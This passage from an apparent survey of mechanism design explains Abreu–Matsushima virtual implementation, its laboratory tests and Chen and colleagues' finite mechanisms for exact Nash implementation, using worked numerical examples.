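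In the integer game, everyone has a reason to name a higher integer than the others. Similarly, each liar here would rather start lying one report later than the other liars. Participants 1 and 3 might both plan to report s throughout in state t, which would change nearly the whole outcome from b to a. But participant 1 would do better to start lying at report 2, giving up less than 0.01 in payoff and saving 0.1 in fines. Participant 3, who gets 2 from either outcome, would rather not lie at all. The list of reports is finite, unlike the integers, so this reasoning ends with nobody lying.

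The fine can be much smaller than the stakes. In state t, participant 1 prefers a to b by 1, which is ten times the fine, but a single lie can never gain them that whole amount. They make a hundred small decisions, each worth less than 0.01 to them, and a lie in any one of them could trigger the full fine.

Strict dominance also rules out the mixed equilibria that are a problem in the modulo game. If only one list of messages survives elimination, it is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed. Abreu and Matsushima (1992) state this as a corollary. Jain and Lombardi (2018) modify the mechanism for social choice rules that accept several outcomes. Their version also uses finitely many messages and accounts for mixed strategies.

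### How small can the fine be?

*Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, an experimental paper, explains that even a very small fine can work if the designer breaks the game into enough pieces. The designer can't choose the fine and the number of pieces separately from the accuracy of the outcome, however. Using the dictator lotteries less often makes a false report 0 cheaper, so the fines must shrink, and smaller fines require smaller pieces. In the three-person example:

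| Chance of a wrong outcome | Larger fine | Reports about the state, per participant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.4 per cent | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 0.04 per cent | 0.001 | 10,000 |

Each extra digit of accuracy requires ten times as many reports. Similar preferences also increase the number needed. In the menu for x, y and z, a participant who values y at 4 loses only 0.5 by claiming to value it at 2. This is one-sixth of the loss of 3 in the three-person example, so the fines could be only one-sixth as large, and the designer would need about six times as many reports.

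The fines don't have to be in money. Glazer and Perry describe how the designer can instead punish a participant by lowering the probability of the outcome that the participant's own report 0 has selected for them. In the three-person example, the designer could move a little probability from participant 1's favourite outcome to outcome b. Participant 1 loses, while the other two do at least as well as before. In state t, replacing c with b raises participant 2's payoff from 1 to 6 and participant 3's from 0 to 2. Similar shifts towards outcome a punish participant 2 or 3 without hurting anyone else.

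### Reporting in turn

The proof requires reports to be secret, because the comparisons in the table assume that no participant can see the others' reports and respond to them. Glazer and Perry point out that a designer may be unable to keep reports secret, especially if the participants want to reveal them. So they let participants report one after another, with every report visible to all.

They reverse the order of the reports. The participants first go through K rounds, taking turns to name the whole profile in each, and report their own preferences only at the end. The fine falls on the *last* person to depart from the reference. These changes suit *backward induction*, the method of working out what people will do at the end of a game and then reasoning back to the beginning.

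At the last move, a participant who lies about themselves loses at least εΔ/n and avoids at most one fine, so they tell the truth. The same holds for everyone before them in that round, so the reference is truthful. The last person to speak in round K is certain to pay the fine if they lie, because nobody can lie after them, and they gain at most ξ/K. They therefore tell the truth, except that they may be indifferent if they were already the last liar from an earlier round and would pay the fine anyway. The same reasoning continues back to the first move, when nobody has lied yet and so nobody is indifferent. Truth-telling throughout is therefore the only outcome. One kind of fine is enough here, and the condition becomes ξ/K < F < εΔ/n.

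A game from Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, illustrates the difference between the two designs. Two players each choose a or b. If both choose a, each gets 100; if both choose b, each gets 200; if they differ, neither gets anything. The designer wants both to choose a. Each player makes ten choices, each worth a tenth of these amounts, and the fine is 50. Since the target is fixed, nobody needs to report their preferences.

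| | Simultaneous choices | Choices in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | b ten times | b ten times |
| Player 2 | a once, then b nine times | b nine times, then a once |
| Who pays the fine | Player 1, whose first b came earlier | Player 1, who chose b last |
| Final payoffs | 130 and 180 | 130 and 180 |

In either design, a player who switches from b to a at the critical point loses at most 200/10 = 20 and may save 50. If the other player has chosen a there, the player who switches gains 10 even before any fine, so this version needs no second punishment. In both designs, the predicted outcome is that the players choose a all ten times and get 100 each, although without fines they would each get 200 from choosing b throughout. Nobody pays a fine in the predicted outcome. Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal used the same game to question whether the threat of a fine would be enough to make players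 give up the result they both prefer.

### Getting the outcome exactly right

Repeated strict dominance cannot deliver exactly the right outcome for a goal that violates monotonicity, so it would not suit a designer with such a goal who could not accept even a small chance of a wrong outcome. If the procedure leaves one list of messages in each state, that list is the only Nash equilibrium, so Maskin's proof that monotonicity is necessary still applies.

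Abreu and Matsushima (1994), in *Exact Implementation*, avoid this limit by removing weakly dominated messages as well as strictly dominated ones. Their result covers any social choice function with three or more participants, provided the designer can randomise and impose fines, which can be arbitrarily small. The mechanism is again finite. Maskin and Sjostrom add the requirement that preferences over lotteries differ between states.

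The mechanism cannot rely on strict dominance if the outcome must be exactly right, because the designer then cannot hold dictator lotteries that may pick c or d when everyone is telling the truth. Suppose the lotteries take place only after a disagreement, and the fines are set so that nobody can lower their own by misreporting their own preferences. A false report about oneself then does no harm when the others agree, but leaves that person worse off when they don't. Such a report is only weakly dominated, so the proof must assume that people avoid it even when they are sure it will make no difference.

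Another difficulty with weak dominance is that the answer can depend on the order in which one removes messages. Each cell of the next table gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If we remove Top first, Right dominates Left, and the row player ends up with 2. If we remove Bottom first, Left dominates Right, and the row player ends up with 1. Abreu and Matsushima's 1994 mechanism gives the same result in any order of removal, so its prediction doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice by the analyst.

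The result strengthens the earlier claim that almost anything is implementable if people avoid dominated messages, because this mechanism is finite, while Palfrey and Srivastava's general proof needed an infinite chain of messages. Chen and colleagues note that the surviving outcome is also the only undominated Nash equilibrium outcome. If the goal is not monotonic, however, small doubts about the state can still overturn the prediction, as they do for other results of this type.

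### What the designer has to assume

The mechanism needs at least three participants so that the others can outvote a lone liar in each piece. The designer must also be willing to leave the outcome to chance, and participants must value a 1 per cent chance of a payoff at a hundredth of that payoff. If somebody valued it at a tenth, a fine set by the formula could be too small.

The requirement that preferences differ is usually mild when the state is common knowledge. It can fail when people have private information, a case that Abreu and Matsushima treated in a companion paper. Kunimoto and Serrano (2010), in *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, discuss an example with three people and two options, A and B. Each person has a private signal, which favours B with probability 0.99, say. B is worth 1 to everyone if at least two signals favour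 it, and otherwise A is worth 1 to everyone. Even someone whose signal favours A thinks the other two signals probably favour B, so everyone prefers B whatever their own signal. Their choices from a menu of fixed lotteries over A and B therefore cannot reveal their signals, and the procedure cannot start without a truthful first report. Finite mechanisms that use repeated strict dominance can achieve only goals that do not depend on the signals. Some other goals can be approximated in equilibrium, but only with an integer game or something like it.

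Adding a third option that is worth nothing to anyone lets the designer tell the signals apart, because people with different signals would now accept different gambles. But Kunimoto and Serrano show that the designer must also be able to punish one person without punishing the others. This is still impossible when all three want the same thing, because any shift of probability that hurts one of them hurts them all.

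Kunimoto and Serrano show why a cleverer finite mechanism would not help. Suppose everyone has identical preferences, and take the messages that lead to the best result the mechanism can give them. Each of these messages is a best reply to the others, so no round of removal eliminates any of them. The designer therefore cannot reach a goal that the group could improve on by lying together. Kunimoto and Serrano prove this for participants with private information and cite related results for complete information. Fines avoid the problem because each person cares about their own money even if they agree about everything else.

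The designer must also carry out the dictator lotteries when they come up. In state t of the three-person example, that means imposing c four times in a hundred even when every participant has told the truth, which the canonical mechanism never does in a truthful equilibrium. But mistakes are far less dangerous under Abreu and Matsushima's rules. Two false reports in the same piece affect less than 1 per cent of the probability, and each of the two participants pays a fine of about 0.1. In the canonical mechanism, two careless participants can trigger the integer game, whose winner may choose anything.

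The hardest part for participants is the reasoning. To see why report 100 should be truthful, a participant has to follow the argument through 101 rounds and be confident that the others have followed it nearly as far. Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, find conditions under which two rounds are enough for participants with private information. The number of messages is then small and doesn't grow as the designer asks for a closer approximation.

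## Do real people behave as these mechanisms require?

Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism relies on participants to follow a long chain of reasoning to its end. The year the mechanism appeared, Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal doubted that people would do this. Economists have since tested the mechanism in the laboratory, along with a version of the canonical mechanism and several mechanisms played in stages.

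### The 1992 dispute

In *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, Glazer and Rosenthal (1992) illustrated their argument with a two-player coordination game. In the version that experimenters later used, each player chooses red or blue. Each gets 480 points if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria, and the designer wants both players to choose blue.

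This is a hard case for the mechanism because red is better for both players and also safer for someone who has no idea what the other will do. When 12 pairs played the game once with no fines, 22 of the 24 players chose red.

Both sides in the dispute discussed a version of the game cut into 100 pieces. In each piece, a matching pair of reds is worth 4.8 points to each player and a matching pair of blues 2.4. The first player to choose red pays a fine of 5 points, and both pay it if they first choose red at the same piece. Since no piece is worth more than 4.8, the fine is enough to eliminate every red choice, one piece at a time. The theory therefore predicts that both players will choose blue in all 100 pieces and earn 240 points each. If both chose red throughout, each would pay the fine and still have 475.

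Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that players "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point", the outcome that people naturally expect each other to choose. Each step in the reasoning is easy, but the later steps require a player to know that the other player knows that she is rational, and every piece adds another layer of such knowledge.

Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, replied that conventional decision theory accepts this kind of reasoning. They also answered an objection based on the paradoxes of common knowledge of rationality. These paradoxes arise when players move in turn, because a player may see a move no rational opponent would have made and must then decide what to expect from that opponent. In their mechanism everyone moves at once, so nobody has to interpret a surprising move.

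Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas, who tested the mechanism in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* (1996), quote both sides' forecasts. Abreu and Matsushima's "gut instinct" was that it would "not fare poorly", while Glazer and Rosenthal "would hesitate to give long odds" on its success. Neither side disputed that a larger fine would discourage red, but they disagreed about what would happen if the designer kept the fine fixed and added more pieces. Abreu and Matsushima's logic implies that this strengthens the mechanism, because the fine becomes larger relative to what is at stake in each piece. Glazer and Rosenthal's logic implies that it may weaken the mechanism, because the chain of reasoning gets longer.

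### Cutting the game into 4, 8 or 12 pieces

Sefton and Yavas recruited 90 students at Pennsylvania State University and put 30 in each of three sessions. The fine was always 90 points, but the game had 4, 8 or 12 pieces. They thought 100 pieces would be unmanageable on paper forms. After a practice round, each student played 14 times for money, with a new anonymous opponent every time.

| Pieces | Value of matching reds in one piece | Prediction | Typical behaviour |
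|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120, more than the fine | Any two identical sequences are an equilibrium | Blue throughout, by the end |
| 8 | 60, less than the fine | Blue 8 times | 3 or 4 blues, then red |
| 12 | 40, less than the fine | Blue 12 times | 3 or 4 blues, then red |

Students rarely chose the predicted sequence, blue throughout, in the sessions where the theory required it. In the last seven rounds of the sessions with 8 and 12 pieces, only one decision in thirty was blue throughout. With 4 pieces, where the theory allows many other equilibria, 29 of the 30 students chose blue throughout in the final round.

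Almost all of the students' sequences began with some blues and then switched to red until the end. Sefton and Yavas treat the number of blues before the switch as the number of steps of reasoning a student carried out. That number was about three or four in every session, which is all or most of the choices with 4 pieces but only about a third of them with 12. Adding pieces therefore lowered the share of blue choices, the opposite of what Abreu and Matsushima's logic implies.

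Stopping early also earned the pair more. With 12 pieces, two players who both switch to red after four blues get 4 × 20 + 8 × 40 − 90 = 310 points each, compared with 240 if both follow the theory. Either could have gained another 50 by choosing blue once more, which loses 40 on that piece but avoids the fine of 90. The students did not take this gain, even though they would never meet the same opponent again. The data don't show whether they missed the next step or saw it and doubted that their opponents had.

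The students showed little sign that more time would have led them to behave as the mechanism requires. By the end, most were repeating the same sequence from one round to the next.

Abreu and Matsushima pointed out that a designer could explain the mechanism to the players. Sefton and Yavas gave no such explanation, partly because students might have taken it as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. They add that an explanation works only if each player believes the other has also been persuaded. Explaining this game would also be awkward because the designer would be showing the players how to earn less.

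### A target that both players prefer

In their second experiment, Sefton and Yavas used a game in which blue is better for both players but riskier. In other experiments, people had tended to settle on the safe equilibrium in this game, so the designer would be helping the players get what they both want. Neither side in the 1992 dispute doubted that the mechanism could do this.

Another 90 students took part under the same procedures, with a fine of 160 points. Choosing blue throughout was again the theory's only prediction with 8 or 12 pieces, but not with 4.

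| Pieces | Sequences that were blue throughout |
|---|---|
| 4 | 43 per cent over the 14 rounds |
| 8 | 11 of 30 in the first round, none in the last |
| 12 | 38 per cent over the 14 rounds, with little change |

Moving from 8 to 12 pieces helped this time, as Abreu and Matsushima would have expected. But the session with 4 pieces still had the most all-blue play, and with 8 pieces the students gradually abandoned the sequence the theory predicted. So the unpopular target in the first experiment can't fully explain why the mechanism failed there.

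The comparison between 8 and 12 pieces is less reliable than it looks because each number was tested in only one session. The 30 students in a session repeatedly faced one another's choices, so a few early rounds could have shifted the whole group's behavior in one direction.

### Reporting in turn

Glazer and Perry had argued that people would find it easier to reason backwards through a game in which players move in turn. Katok and colleagues tested this in 2000 with 174 students, in five sessions of each design. They used the game described earlier, with ten choices and a fine of 50. Both designs should lead the players to choose *a* every time, although both players would rather have *b*.

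| | Simultaneous choices | Choices in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome, first paid round | 0 of 43 games | 3 of 44 games |
| Predicted outcome, all paid rounds | 15 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Predicted outcome, final round | 30 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Undominated strategies, all paid rounds | 95 per cent | 98 per cent (second movers) |

The 95 per cent in the last row shows only that nearly everyone took one step of reasoning, whereas the prediction requires ten. When the choices are simultaneous, every sequence that begins with *a* is undominated, and half of the 1,024 possible sequences begin with *a*.

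The students did learn, as they began with about three or four choices of a, much like the students in 1996, but mostly chose a by the final round. The predicted outcome is also a strict measure, because a single b from either player counts as a failure. Over the last seven rounds, an average of 75 per cent of choices were a in the simultaneous sessions, compared with 58 per cent in the others.

The averages do not show how much the sessions differed. In one simultaneous session, 59 per cent of games in the last seven rounds had the predicted outcome, and in two others none did. Because the results vary so much, the simultaneous design's advantage is mostly not statistically significant, but the experiment provides no evidence that taking turns makes the reasoning easier.

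The learning is only partly encouraging for a designer. People who use the same mechanism every week may come close to the prediction, but people who use it once, say to settle a single contract, would behave more like the students in their first round. Playing repeatedly with the same partner may help. Katok and colleagues cite an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Sefton in which the mechanism did better under those conditions, though the mechanism's target was the equilibrium both players preferred.

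The limit of three or four steps fits what economists have found in other games. Katok and colleagues cite work by Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta, whose subjects usually played the equilibrium when finding it took one or two rounds of elimination, but much less often when it took three. A mechanism that needs only two rounds, such as the one by Arya, Glover and Young, should therefore be more likely to work than one that needs a hundred.

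People can fail at even one step of reasoning. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) point out that dominant strategies have a mixed record of predicting behaviour. Many people fail to play them in second-price auctions, and in Deferred Acceptance and Top Trading Cycles, two well-known procedures for matching people with places. A designer therefore can't assume that people will be honest just because honesty is always their best choice.

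These experiments tested only the part of Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism that combines many small pieces with a fine for the first departure. They used two players instead of three or more, and the target was fixed in advance, so nobody reported their preferences and there were no dictator lotteries. The experimenters also chose games in which the players' interests coincide. In the three-person example with outcomes a to e, participant 2 would lose heavily from a joint lie in state t, so the participants would not share a temptation like the one in the first game.

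### A canonical mechanism in the laboratory

Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (2003), in *An experiment on Nash implementation*, tested a version of the canonical mechanism with a modulo game. They ran four sessions in Barcelona, each with 15 people who played ten rounds in changing groups of three. At the start of each round, an experimenter drew a coloured card to determine the state and told everybody the result. The participants' rankings, from best to worst, were these:

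| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, a, b |
| Participant 2 | b, c, a | c, a, b | a, b, c |
| Participant 3 | c, a, b | a, b, c | b, c, a |
| Right outcome | a | c | b |

In every state, the right outcome was one participant's favourite, another's second choice and the third's worst. Favourites were worth 1,500 pesetas, second choices 1,000 and worst outcomes 500, and the experimenters paid each person for one round drawn at random.

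Each of the three participants named a colour, an outcome and a number from 1 to 3. If all three named the same colour, they got the right outcome for that colour. If only two agreed, they usually still got the outcome for the colour those two named, but one particular dissenter could change it. For example, when participants 2 and 3 said "red", participant 1 could get b by saying "yellow" or c by saying "green". These were participant 1's favourite outcomes in the yellow and green states, so participant 1 would gain by exposing a false report of red and lose by challenging a true one. If all three named different colours, the remainder when the sum of their numbers was divided by 3 determined who got the outcome they had named.

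The only pure equilibrium outcome in each state is the right one, and the groups reached it in 68 of 100 games. By comparison, a designer who knew only the mix of cards in the box and always guessed the most common colour would expect to be right 42 per cent of the time.

Most of this success did not come from people playing the equilibrium. In only 13 of the 68 successful games did the three participants play a pure equilibrium, in which everyone tells the truth. Much of the rest came about because two honest reports are enough as long as one is from the participant whose favourite is the right outcome. From the rates of honesty, Cabrales and colleagues calculate that this would happen in about 60 per cent of games. The number game can also give the right outcome by luck. The participant whose favourite was the right outcome nearly always told the truth:

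| What the truthful outcome was worth to the participant | Honest reports, no fine | Honest reports, with a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 93 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Second choice | 55 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Worst | 23 per cent | 44 per cent |

The last row shows a weakness in the equilibrium itself. A participant who is due to get their worst outcome loses nothing by lying when the other two are honest, because they can't do any worse. In two sessions, Cabrales and colleagues therefore fined lone dissenters 100 or 200 pesetas. Cabrales's model of gradual adjustment had suggested that such a punishment would keep people telling the truth. With the fines, participants who had the most to lose from honesty told the truth nearly twice as often, and the success rate rose to 80 per cent.

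The number game decided the outcome in 18 per cent of games without the fine and 7 per cent with it. So people sometimes disagreed in the way that Maskin's theorem excludes. When they do, a random winner who asks for their own favourite produces the right outcome only a third of the time.

### Were people telling the truth for its own sake?

Some of the truth-telling in the Barcelona experiment is hard to explain by money alone. Suppose the state is red and participant 1 says so. If participant 2 also says "red", the outcome is a, the worst one for participant 2. Any other report gives participant 2 at least as much and sometimes more, yet people in this position told the truth 23 per cent of the time. They didn't seem confused about the game, since 84 per cent of the outcomes people named were their true favourites.

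Cabrales and colleagues suggest that some people like telling the truth and that some dislike risk. They calculate that the choices of people in this position make sense if honesty is worth about 193 pesetas to them and they are mildly risk-averse. They call this explanation ad hoc, and they chose both values to fit the behaviour they wanted to explain. Showing that people have such a taste for honesty would take a different experiment.

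If people behave as these mechanisms require, designers can achieve more than Maskin's theorem allows. *Implementation with Evidence*, by Kartik and Tercieux, replaces Maskin monotonicity with a weaker condition for settings in which people can offer evidence or find some reports more costly than others. The condition is necessary for implementation, and also sufficient in economic environments. In some settings, a small preference for honesty is enough for every social choice function to meet it.

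The Barcelona result is the best evidence that ordinary people can use a canonical mechanism, but it doesn't show that the modulo game is useful. Cabrales and colleagues compared the mechanism with an uninformed guess, not with a simpler rule such as following the majority, which might have done as well if people in this setting tend to be honest anyway. The experiment also doesn't show what people would do with unlimited numbers, since a session has to end and the highest number allowed was 3.

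Cabrales and colleagues warn that a case with three states, three outcomes and three people is easy to understand. With three people, two must report the truth to reach the right outcome through the usual rules; in larger groups, all but one must. They conjecture that people who dislike risk might tell the truth to avoid the number game. The game would then deter lying even if nobody reasoned about its equilibria, but nobody has yet shown that it has this effect.

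### Challenges and retaliation

Staged mechanisms require less reasoning, but people must be willing to challenge a lie and must expect others to do so. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested Moore and Repullo's approach with buyers and sellers. A substantial number of people lied even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. Many of the liars thought their partners were not very rational.

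The earlier example of a good worth 14 or 10 shows why such beliefs matter. A buyer who falsely says "low" gains 4 if the seller accepts the lower price and loses 1 if the seller challenges. Lying therefore pays on average if the buyer thinks the chance of a challenge is below 80 per cent. In theory, the seller is certain to challenge, but a buyer doesn't need to be very pessimistic to doubt this.

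Sellers may have good reason not to challenge a buyer's lie. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke retaliation against people who make legitimate challenges. In the same example, a buyer caught lying loses only 1 by refusing the good instead of buying it, but the refusal costs the seller 24, because the seller then pays a fine of 9 instead of receiving 15. If the seller thinks that more than about one buyer in five would retaliate this way, it is safer to accept the lie and take the 10.

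This failure differs from the one in Sefton and Yavas's experiments. The buyer may understand the mechanism perfectly and still prefer revenge to one more unit of profit. A bigger fine, which in theory makes honesty more attractive, can then make the problem worse. Fehr and colleagues explained the behaviour they saw by adding a preference for returning kindness and unkindness to the theory. They then used the extended theory to design a new mechanism, which produced high rates of truth-telling and efficient trade.

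Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, proposed two-stage mechanisms in which participants first report simultaneously. The theory assumes much less about what participants conclude from surprises. They must be rational and expect rationality from one another at the start, but they may believe anything after a move that nobody expected. Under complete information, these mechanisms can fully implement any social choice function, monotonic or not.

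They also work well with real people. In the laboratory, one of them led participants to tell the truth both when they knew the state and when they were slightly unsure of it, and it produced more honesty and efficiency than several rival mechanisms. It also helped with the *hold-up problem*, in which two trading partners invest too little because each fears that the other will capture the benefit through bargaining. The mechanism could induce both sides to invest efficiently. Participants were willing to use it when given the choice, which matters because contracts are voluntary.

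## Can a finite mechanism do exactly what the integer game does?

Abreu and Matsushima's finite mechanisms also have drawbacks. One has a small chance of giving the wrong outcome. The other relies on people avoiding weakly dominated messages, which they may not do if they are even slightly unsure of the state. Maskin's integer game, with its unlimited integers, was still the general method for getting exactly the right outcome in every Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed.

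Chen and colleagues showed in 2022 that a finite mechanism can replace the integer game if the designer can use lotteries and payments. Such a mechanism can implement a social choice function exactly, taking mixed equilibria into account, if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. The result holds even with two participants and doesn't need the no-veto-power condition, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium.

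In exchange, the theorem assumes more about preferences than Maskin's does. A participant's payoff must be the value of the outcome plus any money received, and there must be a limit to how much anyone values an outcome. The designer must also know which preferences are possible, including how strong they are.

### Two reports instead of a number

Each participant sends a *self-report*, which describes only their own preferences, and a *full report*, which describes everyone's. The designer draws two participants at random and makes one the claimant and the other the checker. The designer then tests the state proposed in the claimant's full report against the checker's self-report.

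For each state that someone might claim, the designer prepares a list of *test outcomes* in advance. A self-report counts as a challenge if there is an outcome that the checker would like no better than the proposed one if the claim were true, but would like better if the self-report were true. The checker doesn't have to request anything, because an honest self-report triggers the challenge. Three rules then determine the outcome:

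1. If the two full reports name the same state and the checker's self-report doesn't challenge it, the outcome is the right one for that state.
2. If the claimant's full report describes a combination of preferences that occurs in no state, the designer uses a dictator lottery based on one of the two self-reports, chosen at random.
3. In every other case, the designer uses such a lottery with a small probability ε. Otherwise the result is the test outcome if there is a challenge, and the proposed outcome if there isn't.

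In the three-person example with outcomes a to e, the test outcomes could be these:

| Claim | Checker's self-report | Test outcome | Checker's payoff if the claim is true | Checker's payoff if the self-report is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, giving a | Participant 1 reports t | c | 3 instead of 6 | 6 instead of 3 |
| s, giving a | Participant 2 reports t | b, and participant 2 pays 2 | 1 instead of 2 | 4 instead of 2 |
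| t, giving b | Participant 1 reports s | a, and participant 1 pays 2 | 1 instead of 2 | 4 instead of 2 |
| t, giving b | Participant 2 reports s | d | 3 instead of 6 | 6 instead of 3 |

Payments allow a second participant to expose each lie. Under the canonical mechanism, participant 2 could not break a false consensus on s. At a price of 2, however, participant 2 wants b only if the state is t, so asking for b reveals that the consensus is false.

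When there are more than two possible preferences, several self-reports may challenge the same claim with different test outcomes. The designer then pools these outcomes and assigns each challenging self-report the one ranked highest by the reported preference. Chen and colleagues call this the *best challenge scheme*. Under it, a checker never does worse by being honest.

The proof needs honesty to be strictly better, not just never worse. The designer therefore adds the dictator lotteries, which have this effect whenever they might come up. The designer also charges everyone a penalty when a lottery comes up, large enough to make the lottery worse for everyone than any ordinary outcome or test outcome. In the example, a penalty of 7 is enough. With ε at 5 per cent, participant 1 expects at least 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 7 = 5.35 from challenging a false claim of s, compared with 3 from leaving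 it alone. The penalty also makes a false challenge strictly worse for the checker, even if the test outcome is just as good as the proposed one.

### Payments that spread the truth

So far, participants have a reason to be honest only in their self-reports. To make them honest in their full reports too, the designer compares what participants i and j each say about j in their full reports.

- If they match, neither pays.
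- If they differ and i's version matches j's self-report, j pays i an amount η.
- If they differ and i's version doesn't match j's self-report, both pay η to the designer.

The amount η must be larger than the most a participant could gain or lose from a change in the outcome. In the example, payoffs from outcomes and lotteries lie between −7 and 6, so η = 14 is large enough. A participant's self-report never affects their own payments, so they have no reason to distort it to save money.

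Suppose the true state is t, but every self-report and full report describes state s, so the outcome is a. Participant 1 can correct their self-report, which turns it into a challenge whenever participant 1 is the checker. Participant 1 is the checker a third of the time, and then expects at least 5.35 instead of 3. The lie is therefore not an equilibrium.

Suppose participant 1 does report honestly about themselves but keeps the lie in their full report. Participant 3 can then correct the part of their own full report about participant 1 and collect 14 from participant 1. The corrected report contains a combination of preferences that occurs in neither state, so it may lead to a dictator lottery, but the payment is worth more than participant 3 could lose from the lottery.

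If everyone reports t truthfully, nobody gains by changing a message. A participant who changes a full report loses at least 14. A false self-report from participant 1 would sometimes produce outcome a with a payment of 2, which is worth 1 to participant 1, while b is worth 2.

### Why every equilibrium gives the right outcome

Chen and colleagues' proof covers both pure and mixed equilibria. It starts from the strict incentive for honest self-reports. Someone who sometimes sends a false self-report must be certain, whenever they do, that it cannot lead to a lottery, because otherwise they would gain by correcting it. This means that their full report matches everyone else's and that there is no challenge between them and anyone else. The rest of the proof has three steps.

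1. *Contagion of truth.* If j's self-report is always true, everyone else's full report must describe j correctly. Suppose i's doesn't. If j's full report is correct about j, i saves η by correcting the mistake. If j's full report is wrong about j, i receives η after the correction, and received nothing or paid η before it. Either way i gains at least η, which is more than any change in the outcome could cost. There is also pressure on j. If all the others describe j in the same way, j's own full report must agree with them, even if they are wrong.
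2. *Consistency.* All full reports must name the same state. This follows from the first step if every self-report is true. If i's self-report is sometimes false, i's full report must match everyone else's at those times. Since the participants randomise independently, this is possible only if all the others always name one particular state. If i sometimes sent a different full report, the mismatch could lead to lotteries, so the others' self-reports would have to be true. Then i would always describe the others correctly and would always agree with them about i, so i's full report could not vary after all.
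3. *No challenge.* Suppose somebody's self-report challenges the state that everyone has named. Lotteries are then possible, so all self-reports must be true, and by the first step the full reports must be true too. But there are no test outcomes for challenging a true claim.

So in any equilibrium, everyone names the same state and nobody challenges it. If the outcome for that state were wrong, Maskin monotonicity would guarantee a whistle-blower whose honest self-report would challenge the state. The outcome is therefore right, and nobody pays because the full reports match.

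The self-report replaces the integer in Maskin's message. When participants disagree, the integer game has no equilibrium, but a finite contest always has one once mixed strategies are allowed. Chen and colleagues instead make participants report honestly whenever they disagree. Honest participants who know the state give the same report, so they can't disagree in equilibrium. The proof never relies on a participant having no best reply.

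Unlike in Abreu and Matsushima's 1992 mechanism, the dictator lotteries are used only after a mismatch, an impossible report or a challenge, so the equilibrium outcome is exactly right. But the argument assumes that the participants are in equilibrium, an assumption the 1992 mechanism did not require.

### How far the result extends

With three or more participants, the same approach works for social choice rules that accept several outcomes in a state. Each participant also names an outcome, and the designer considers the one named by all or all but one of them, or otherwise participant 1's choice. Participants may now agree on the state but randomise between two outcomes, only one of which somebody would challenge, so Chen and colleagues fine a participant whose named outcome someone else challenges. Maskin monotonicity is again necessary and sufficient, and every right outcome results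 from a pure equilibrium.

The mechanism's equilibrium outcomes also stay close to the right ones when participants are almost certain of the state, because the mechanism is finite and all its Nash equilibria give the right outcome when they are certain. Chung and Ely's robust mechanism needed an integer game, and their result covered only pure equilibria.

In two special cases with at least three participants, the designer needs only reports of the state. One is the case where only pure equilibria matter. If a single participant dissents, the designer uses a test outcome and charges 2η to the participant who follows the dissenter in a fixed order. That participant can reduce the charge by joining the dissenter, so a lone dissent is never an equilibrium. If the disagreement is wider, everyone outside the largest group pays η. Like a modulo game, this version has bad mixed equilibria.

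The other case is when every combination of individual preferences is a possible state. One description of each person's preferences is then enough, even with mixed equilibria. The three-person example doesn't qualify, because participant 1 never has the preferences of state s while participant 2 has those of state t.

In the working-paper version, Chen and colleagues also allow infinitely many states. If the states form a compact set (roughly, one without gaps or endless stretches) and payoffs and the right outcomes vary continuously with the state, the mechanism can have a compact set of messages and continuous rules. Each participant then has a best reply to anything the others might do, pure or mixed, a property integer games lack. Abreu and Matsushima had left open whether their own theorem could be extended similarly.

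Chen and colleagues also use this extension to find exactly which functions a designer can implement knowing only how people rank the basic outcomes, and not how strongly they feel. The mechanism must then work for every set of payoffs that fits the rankings. The functions that can be implemented this way are those that satisfy a variant of monotonicity.

### Participants who learn from regret

Even when all the equilibria of a finite mechanism are good, participants still have to find one. Cabrales and Serrano showed that trial and error can lead to the right outcomes, but participants in their model must sometimes try every message that would improve their result. Banerjee and colleagues consider a simpler kind of learning, called *regret matching*, in which participants look back at how much better they would have done with another message.

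After T rounds, a participant's regret for message m′ is the average extra payoff it would have given against the messages the others actually sent:

R(m′) = (1/T) × the sum over past rounds of [payoff from m′ − payoff received].

In the next round, the participant chooses each message with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring messages whose regret is negative. They need to know the rules, their own payoffs and what the others did, but not the others' preferences.

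Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's convergence theorem of 2000 applies to a slightly more detailed version of this rule. Participants look only at the past rounds in which they sent the same message as they just did, and compare how they did with how they would have done by sending each alternative. The more they regret not sending an alternative, the more likely they are to switch to it. If everyone learns this way, the long-run pattern of play approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*, which the simpler version doesn't guarantee. In a correlated equilibrium, participants behave as if a mediator had randomly drawn a list of messages, one for each participant, and privately told each of them their own, and nobody gains by sending a different one. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but there can be many others, so a designer may have more bad equilibria to remove.

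Banerjee and colleagues, again assuming lotteries and payments, prove that Maskin monotonicity is still necessary and sufficient for implementing a social choice function with two or more participants. The 2022 proof doesn't carry over directly, because its second step relies on participants randomising independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a participant's own message may reveal something about the others' messages.

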